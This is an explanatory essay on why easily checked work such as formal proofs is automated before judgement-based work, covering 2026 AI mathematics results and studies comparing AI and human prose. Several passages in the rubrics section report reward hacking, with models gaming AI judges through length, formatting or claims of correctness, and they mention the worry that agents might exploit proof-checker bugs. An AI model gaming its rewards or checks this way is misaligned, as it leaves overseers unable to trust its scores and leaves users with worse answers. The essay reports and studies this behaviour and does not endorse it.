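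More tries do not help with this. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the general formula for a system that picks at random among the answers its checker accepts. If each try has probability *a* of being both right and accepted, and probability *s* of being accepted at all, the chance of submitting a right answer after *N* tries is (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right. For the model in the example, the formula gives these chances of success.

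| Tries | Perfect checker | Checker passes 1% of wrong answers | Checker passes 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 52% | 17% |
| 200 | 98% | 67% | 17% |

To be right 95% of the time, this system would need a checker that passed only about one in 930 wrong answers. The checker would have to be even stricter for harder problems, because fewer of the candidate answers are right, so one that is good enough for homework may be useless for an open conjecture.

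Real systems do worse than the table because their tries are not independent. Iyengar reports that a small model from Meta solved competition problems from the MATH set 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding more AI judges is a poor remedy, since a third of the wrong answers on a related test were accepted by at least six of eight judges. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) add that if submitting a wrong answer has bad consequences, the best number of tries is often below ten.

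A flawed checker does less damage in training if its mistakes are random. In the example, a right answer always earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1 on average, so training still pushes the model towards right answers. Once the model is right half the time, 91% of the answers the checker accepts are right. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Consistent mistakes can do more damage. At the start, 83% of the accepted answers in the example are wrong. If most of those share some feature, such as a confident tone, training will reinforce the tone far more often than correct mathematics.

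Training can also use an answer key, but an unsolved problem has none. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems that anyone can check as they stand, such as a coding task that comes with tests, from competition problems that a program can mark only because somebody already knows the answer. A system searching for a solution to an unsolved problem needs a check that works without a known answer, which in mathematics means checking the proof itself.

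### Checks from strong to weak

How much training and search can achieve therefore depends on the kind of check available. Here are five, roughly in order of strength.

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean confirms every step of a proof | Someone must confirm that the formal statement means what was intended |
| Software tests | A program gives the right output for 50 inputs | The program may fail on the 51st |
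| Slow real-world outcome | Patients' health, a novel's sales | Results take months or years, and luck affects them |
| Agreement among experts | Doctors grade a diagnosis | Expert time is expensive, and experts can share a mistake |
| No agreed standard | Whether a poem is any good | Competent readers disagree |

Formal proof is a much better check on mathematical work than the usual method of looking at the final answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that models often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, especially on harder problems, and that extra attempts don't fix this.

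The order of the middle rows is debatable. Drug trials rank above panels of doctors here because they provide better evidence, but no developer can run 160,000 drug trials to train a model. Speed also varies widely within the drug trial's row. A publisher waits a year to learn whether a novel has sold, while an advertiser can show two headlines to thousands of people and count the clicks within hours. For someone who cares only about clicks, advertising copy is therefore easier to check than fiction.

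A single piece of work usually needs several kinds of check. A program can confirm in a second that a book cover's file has the right dimensions and colours for the printer. Most designers would agree on whether the title is too close to the edge. Sales figures arrive much later and depend on the author, the price and the reviews as well as the cover. There may be no agreed answer to whether the cover suits the book.

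People can also make work easier to check. Wei points out that once somebody has prepared an answer key or a good set of tests, every later check takes little effort. Preparing these takes judgement, since whoever writes the tests has to decide what matters.

### Rubrics, preferences and AI judges

Developers have strong reasons to extend this kind of training to work without an answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real LLM use is open-ended, such as advice, explanation and creative writing. An older approach is to collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its scores as rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that such preference models need many comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.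 The model being trained then learns to produce those features, which raises its score without improving its work. This is called reward hacking. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1's reasoning training because it feared reward hacking, and added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage.

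Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI replaced the single preference score with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each question. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, so an answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one scores 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65. Training with an answer key is a special case in which the rubric has only one criterion. In the version that worked best, the judge sees the rubric and gives the answer one overall mark, without adding up weights.

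Researchers tested the method on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one experiment, a small model scored 23.9% after training on an AI judge's marks out of ten and 35.9% after training with rubrics written by an AI model. Rubrics written by people did about as well (34.8%). But the AI model had a good reference answer to work from when it wrote its rubrics. Without one, the score fell to 32.0%, so the method's results still depend on somebody having known a good answer.

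Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, was the judge in training and, in the main comparison, also marked the final test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also from Scale AI, later trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models from different companies re-mark the answers (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% at the start of medical training and 65% by the end. Often the criterion had two parts and the answer covered only one.

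With a better judge in training, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even so, when strong AI judges compared whole answers without seeing a rubric, they preferred the model as it had been before training. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in medical consultations. Training raised the model's score for covering the expected points by 5 percentage points, but its score for appropriateness, which the training had not rewarded, fell by 28.

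*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder trick, in which answers could get high marks from an AI judge merely by claiming to be correct. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that better judges reduce reward hacking but cannot prevent it when the rubric leaves out something important. This is another example of Polanyi's paradox, since people cannot put everything they know about a good answer into a rubric, and a model in training will exploit what they leave out.

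Fiction is a harder test, and Motwani and colleagues got better results from it than this record would suggest. They observed that a model can often tell which of two stories is better even when it cannot reliably write the better one. To train a small model, they had it write several stories for each prompt, and an unchanging copy of the original model compared the stories in pairs. The copy first judged them on a single criterion, such as the coherence of the plot, and the researchers added another every 100 training steps. When they trained on one criterion alone, the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Three professional annotators later judged 500 pairs and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

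This is real progress on work without an answer key, with human readers as the final judges. But the comparison was with the same small model before training, which is a low bar, and nobody compared the stories with professional writers' work. The improvement also came mostly from taste that the model already had. For the best human work, the important open question is whether the method can train a model to write better than its own taste allows.

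The team also trained a model on health questions, where the criteria are closer to facts, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. The results were similar whether the judge compared answers in pairs or scored each one separately. For fiction, switching to separate scores cut the trained model's win rate over the original model from 73.9% to 55.7%, as judged by an AI. These results fit the idea that checkability is a matter of degree and that training gets harder as the criteria get vaguer.

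AI companies seem to find these methods worth using despite their faults. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics now matter in large-scale training.

### Other explanations

Besides checkability, the amount of training data could also explain why AI masters one kind of work before another. It explains much of the difficulty with physical work, since people have written billions of pages but recorded very little of what their hands do. It doesn't explain mathematics well. There is far more published fiction than research mathematics, and hardly any of the mathematics is in a formal language, so if only data mattered, AI would master novels before theorems. The explanation fails partly because a good check produces new data. Every attempt that passes is a new correct example, and a developer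 can generate as many as the available computing power allows.

Commercial incentives explain AI companies' focus on software very well, because these companies both sell to programmers and employ them. They explain the focus on mathematics less well, since almost nobody buys theorems, although a famous proof is good publicity. Incentives, unlike checkability, can also explain why companies moved so early into marketing copy and stock images. There are only weak checks on quality in those fields, but there are many customers, and plenty of them will accept work well below the best professional standard.

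For professional work, the most serious alternative to the checkability explanation is that AI systems lack context. The statement of a mathematical problem contains nearly everything a solver needs, but a brief for a logo might leave out that the client hates green or that a competitor has just rebranded. A human designer learns these things in meetings. If an AI system fails only because it lacks this information, giving it the emails and meeting notes would fix the problem without better training or checking. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because work that depends on unstated context is usually also hard to check.

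Physical skill is a separate case. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and only seems difficult because people are not very good at it.

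Moravec's paradox is a problem for any simple version of verifier's law. House wiring is easy to check, since an electrician can test each circuit with a meter in a few minutes, but electricians still do the work. Wei would presumably point to speed, which he credits for the digital world's faster progress. A model can attempt a mathematical problem thousands of times in an hour, while a robot would need a day and a lot of cable for each attempt to wire a house. That reply is fair, but it narrows the claim to tasks where attempts are quick and use few materials, so the fair comparison is between different kinds of desk work.

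### What the evidence should look like

If tasks are automated in order of how easily they can be checked, AI should reach a professional standard on the checkable parts of a job well before the parts that rest on judgement. For example, an AI editor should be reliable at correcting references before it is reliable at deciding which chapter to cut. Missing context would also produce this gap, but the gap should then mostly close once the AI has the same documents and conversations as the professional. If the gap stays wide even then, checkability is the better explanation.

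A second prediction is that in writing and design, models' scores from AI judges should rise faster than their win rates in blind comparisons judged by professionals, because developers can train models at scale against AI judges but not against experienced human ones. If the win rates rise just as fast, rubrics and AI judges are capturing more tacit knowledge than the medical experiments suggest, and judgement will be automated sooner than the theory implies.

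Finally, if checkable work is automated first, progress should speed up more in a field that has recently gained an easy, reliable way to check results than in neighbouring work without one. Mathematics is the best place to test this, because proof checkers cover only part of a mathematician's work. AI should have advanced much further at proving statements than at deciding which ones are worth proving.

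## What can AI now do in mathematics?

Mathematicians have used computers in proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to work through the nearly two thousand cases of the four-colour theorem. For decades, people usually supplied the argument and computers did the casework. LLMs began to change this around 2025. That spring, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one result in a few months. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their solutions in ordinary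 prose.

Since then AI has settled many open questions, including two Millennium Prize problems and half of a third. Nearly all of this work consists of proving or disproving statements that people had already written down, which is only part of what mathematicians do.

### From a statement to a checked proof

Before a computer can check a proof, somebody has to write the theorem in a formal language, and most mathematicians who do this use Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that people leave the checking to software. Lean users can also build on Mathlib, a shared library whose definitions human experts have reviewed.

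Stating a theorem is a separate job from proving it, and is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a short version that Lean accepts as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

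The model then looks for a proof. It can write ordinary mathematical prose and translate it later, or write Lean directly and use the error messages to find the steps that fail. The amount of searching varies widely. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, or about a hundred years of work if every agent ran throughout. A month later OpenAI released results on 372 problems and said that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

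Those later results were cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and most attempts failed. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total cost per result was about eleven times higher, which is still at most a couple of months' pay for a junior researcher.

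Finally, a small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, confirms every step. The kernel can also have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in them in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has never seen an agent do this unasked, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own reliability.

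Mathematicians needed all these precautions on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers worked through four questions that Buzzard had posed eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their answers.

1. Is the formal statement the right one? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
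2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs 175,187 separate files with no rejections. One independent checker processed the whole proof in 28 minutes. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions are more than 250,000 pages long, which would take a referee 34 years to read at twenty pages a day.

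### What the checker leaves open

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to specify because Mathlib already contained its statement. In other subjects the definitions may not exist yet. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of every finite group of symmetries. The theorem's formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A garbled version would probably have been false, and so impossible to prove, though it could also have been true and much easier to prove.

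Readers also have to check that the Lean code covers the theorem in the paper's title. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that does not state the main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers is about an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

A valid formal proof can accompany a faulty written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem is true either way, but anyone who wants to know why will turn to the written proof, which the Lean check doesn't verify.

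Lean does not assess a theorem's importance, record who thought of each step in the proof, or test whether anyone understands it. A person can be certain that all 17 million lines are correct without having any idea why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### Two early disproofs

An unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture during an evaluation in May, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grew barely faster than *n*, but the model proved that it grows faster than he thought. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

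By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. A calculation called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the entire map. Mathematicians can check the counterexample by calculating its determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

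The October release suggests that AI can do more than find counterexamples like these two, which suit trial and error. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of its 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

### Blowup and the dispute over credit

In September, OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup, when a smooth outside force acts on it. The Millennium Prize version of the problem allows an outside force, such as a propeller's, as long as it is smooth, according to Quanta Magazine. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts the proof as only the second solution of a Millennium problem.

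People had been working towards such a result for years. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct blowups, which Tao (2026) summarised on Mastodon. Their method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, and the slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it takes over. However, the forces in their constructions were not quite smooth enough. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used AI to extend the method to fully smooth forces for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They were building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, as Tao (2026) makes clear in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*. Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form, and events forced them to publish much sooner than they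 had planned.

OpenAI's announcement came at almost the same time. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model, according to Live Science. Outsiders would need dated drafts, the model's training records, and logs of what the agents were given to settle this, and OpenAI holds most of these. The answer matters for automation as well as for credit. Either way, the agents showed that they could carry out a very hard plan, but if they didn't start from Buckmaster's, they also showed that they could form one.

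In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that blowup can happen in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes heavy use of AI in both proofs. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that experts had expected to work. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and the mathematicians then prove that an exact solution exists nearby. Both proofs have Lean versions. Tao calls the Euler paper human-readable, but thinks the Navier–Stokes paper still needs a professional write-up.

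### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on its 372 problems. By OpenAI's count, they solve 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. The results with Lean proofs include the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to a problem. Another is a method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with *n*³ for the school method.

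One of the results is good evidence that the model does more than search. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that four colours are not enough. When Bill Gasarch, who blogs with Fortnow, heard that OpenAI had ruled out five colours as well, he assumed that the model had found a bigger network. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, explains that the model instead proved that if any five-colouring exists, then so does a better-behaved kind, called weak measurable, and then that no weak measurable five-colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but they had not used the weak kind to draw a conclusion about all colourings.

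The manuscripts without Lean proofs are less reliable. OpenAI has withdrawn three of them because of a sign error, and 14 other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which Fortnow had Claude compile as an index of the computer science results, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalised results could have issues.

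The model solved fewer than 10% of the October problems, compared with 45% of those in an earlier, smaller announcement. The October problems may have been harder, since the list covered most areas of mathematics.

### A faster algorithm and a quantum field theory

OpenAI handled its next results, on 26 October, differently. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts a form of raw research data, and says the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand the manuscripts.

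One manuscript refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out minor factors, it is

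2^(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*).

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. But it shrinks so slowly that with a million variables it is still about 0.97, ignoring a constant factor. The result won't speed up software, but it overturns a good deal of theory, because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

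Anthropic posted its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People then did much of the work to make the result understandable. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

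Another manuscript concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had relied on the theory for decades without a proof that its equations define anything consistent. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that the version of the theory without matter is well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and three other outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

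### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a simple estimate.

In August, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but its attempt raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's October release then excluded zeros from a strip on either side of the line, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers that limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). For primes below ten million billion (10^16), the limit falls from about a hundred trillion to about a hundred million.

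The November proof took months of work, with an expert guiding the model. By Alpöge's account, he set the direction by choosing to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler case, and he found the setting where they might work again. Claude supplied much of the technical argument, including steps that astonished him, and was far ahead of him by the end. He published the Lean code before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it. Five days later, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still had neither a complete human explanation nor recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

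Google DeepMind worked in a similar way on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. On 2 December it posted a proof of one case. A team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems, according to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026).

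Nobody has published a comparison in which a model attempted the same problem with and without an expert, so we can't conclude that deep number theory still needs a human guide while computer science doesn't. OpenAI's October result on the zeta function also counts against that conclusion, because it was deep number theory too. Leech and colleagues infer that the result took far more computing than the company's usual three hours.

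### What is still open

P versus NP, probably the most famous unsolved problem, is about whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow sees no progress towards an answer in the October release. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help much either, and it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers would need a 3-SAT algorithm enormously faster than OpenAI's to beat exponential time on every problem whose answers are quick to check, and even that would leave P versus NP unsettled.

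The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the "mass gap", was also open in late November, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, November 2026). A solution must show that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Even the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, was still a draft in mid-November, and it needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

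### A mathematician's work, task by task

This table sorts the 2026 evidence by task. "Alone" means that a person supplied the problem and no further mathematical help.

| Task | AI alone | AI with guidance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Ranked well-known open problems | Little evidence | Posed the problems that AI solved |
| Conjecturing | Guessed intermediate steps within proofs | Proposed key steps in the Riemann proof | Made the famous conjectures |
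| Proving | Unit distance, 3-SAT, most of the October results | Unforced blowup, Riemann, Cohen–Lenstra | Developed many of the methods the proofs use |
| Building theories | New notions for a particular proof | Lean libraries of existing theory | Built the large theories the proofs draw on |
| Simplifying | Little evidence | Little evidence | Shorter proofs of the 3-SAT result |
| Explaining | Papers that even experts find hard to read | A clearer paper on unique games | Talks, conversations, reworked papers |
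| Refereeing | Checking formal proofs | Finding errors in written proofs | Checking statements, judging importance |
| Teaching | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Proving is the task AI has come closest to taking over, and the easiest to check. Formalising proofs has advanced about as fast. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model finished putting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean before a project Buzzard was leading could do so. The proof is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard could compile it only after Anthropic let him use a much larger machine. Ordinary researchers can now formalise their own results too. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

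Refereeing written proofs is harder to classify, but one case suggests that much of it can be automated. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft online on 20 November. About eight hours later, he added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Torres doesn't say how many false alarms the models raised, or whether Conrad already had doubts.

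Choosing problems is the clearest gap, although the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Laboratories asked their models to solve known problems, so the models had little chance to show whether they could pose good ones. Testing this would also be slow, because mathematicians judge a question partly by what it leads to over many years. Fortnow's experience is a small example of how people and AI may divide the work. While reading a new paper, he realised that it could answer a question he had wondered about in the 1990s. Working out the details would have taken him a long time, so he had Claude do it, which took very little of his time.

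### What mathematicians expect to keep

Mathematicians disagree about how much of their work is left, partly because they value different things in it. Hales cares that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough for science and civilisation to depend on. A machine that produces checked proofs provides much of that consistency and reliability.

On 3 September, days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer itself has little practical use, since engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well. Most of the benefit was expected to come from the methods people would invent while solving the problem. Tao's later *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) is an invitation to use AI to deepen, rather than replace, one's own understanding of an argument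 in number theory.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven specialists in formal proof accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They like the idea of putting all of mathematics into a formal language, but fear that doing so as quickly as possible could cause lasting damage. Proofs are now plentiful, so more of the value lies in careful definitions that other people can build on, and proof checkers can't test whether a definition is good.

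In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) expects that people will eventually read and understand the AI proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening versions, but that this will take time. The same post contains some evidence against this forecast. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of OpenAI's unique games proof and got one, and Gasarch wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same for its other papers. So some of the bad writing may reflect what OpenAI asked for rather than what models can do. A fair test would be to give mathematicians either a model's explanation of a proof or an expert's, and see which group could use the ideas on a new problem.

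## How good is AI writing?

No program can check whether prose is good the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, so researchers have to ask readers, who want different things from different texts. People read functional prose, such as reports, advertising copy and news, because they need to know or do something, and literary prose at least partly for the writing itself. Length matters too, since a model that can write an excellent page may not be able to sustain that quality over a 300-page novel. In blind comparisons of short passages, readers now often prefer AI writing to that of trained or famous writers. There is less evidence on whole books, and it is less favorable to AI.

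### Reports, copy and news

People can usually check, at least roughly, whether functional prose does its job. An editor can compare a news report with its sources, and a user can follow a manual and see whether the printer works. On this reasoning, AI should take over technical writing well before fiction, and Frey and Osborne ranked the two in the same order in 2013.

The standard is often modest as well. A tenant's letter of complaint has to be clear and accurate, but it doesn't have to be distinctive. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites an estimate that by late 2024 LLMs had helped with 10% to 24% of the text in areas such as consumer complaints, business communications, job listings and UN press statements. This suggests that many people found the results usable, though it is evidence of adoption rather than quality.

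The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) tested ChatGPT on one small part of a reporter's work, writing the opening of a news story. It took the opening sentences of five stories, each from a different outlet, and had ChatGPT write a rival opening for each, given only the event and the outlet whose style it should copy. Readers then tried to pick the real ones. CJR reports an average score of about 60% across nearly 1,500 responses, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. ChatGPT took the same quiz and got four out of five.

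This was an easy test for the AI, because reporters had already found out what happened and decided it was news. An opening sentence can also sound exactly like NPR's and still be wrong. By contrast, tests of complete work products, such as OpenAI's GDPval, don't measure the quality of the prose separately, because graders mark a report's analysis and writing together.

### Fifty authors in 450 words

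*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a much harder test, in which AI models competed with trained writers at imitating 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The 28 writers came from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) courses, which lead to the highest degree in the field. They earned $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words and had no time limit.

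The writers and the models worked from the same prompt. It contained 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style written by doctoral students of English, and a detailed summary of what the new excerpt should contain. The summary came from a real passage by that author.

Readers then compared pairs of excerpts with the same content, one human and one AI, without being told which was which. To judge quality, they chose the excerpt that was better written overall. To judge style, they also read the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its voice. The readers were the 28 writers, who served as experts and never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

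The researchers ran the contest under two conditions. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had only the prompt. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of a single author, making a separate model for each of 30 living authors. They kept the passages the models would have to imitate out of the training data.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 58/42, or about 1.38, and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are 42/58, or about 0.72. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, about 1.9. A ratio above 1 means readers prefer the AI excerpt, and a ratio below 1 means they prefer the human one.

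This kind of odds ratio makes preferences look stronger than they are, because with only two options it equals the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 0.13, for example, means that experts chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, which is less than three times as often as the AI's, rather than the eight times the ratio might suggest. The table therefore gives the AI's win rate next to each odds ratio.

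| Readers and criterion | Prompt only: odds ratio | Prompt only: AI win rate | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the models had only the prompt, experts strongly preferred the human writing. General readers saw no clear difference in style and thought the AI's excerpts were better written. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI's excerpts for both style and writing quality.

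The experts' verdict on quality after fine-tuning is the least certain of these results. The estimate is 58%, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, which was compared with three human ones, so all the results in the last two columns depend on 30 short pieces of AI writing. But the models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better from a prompt alone.

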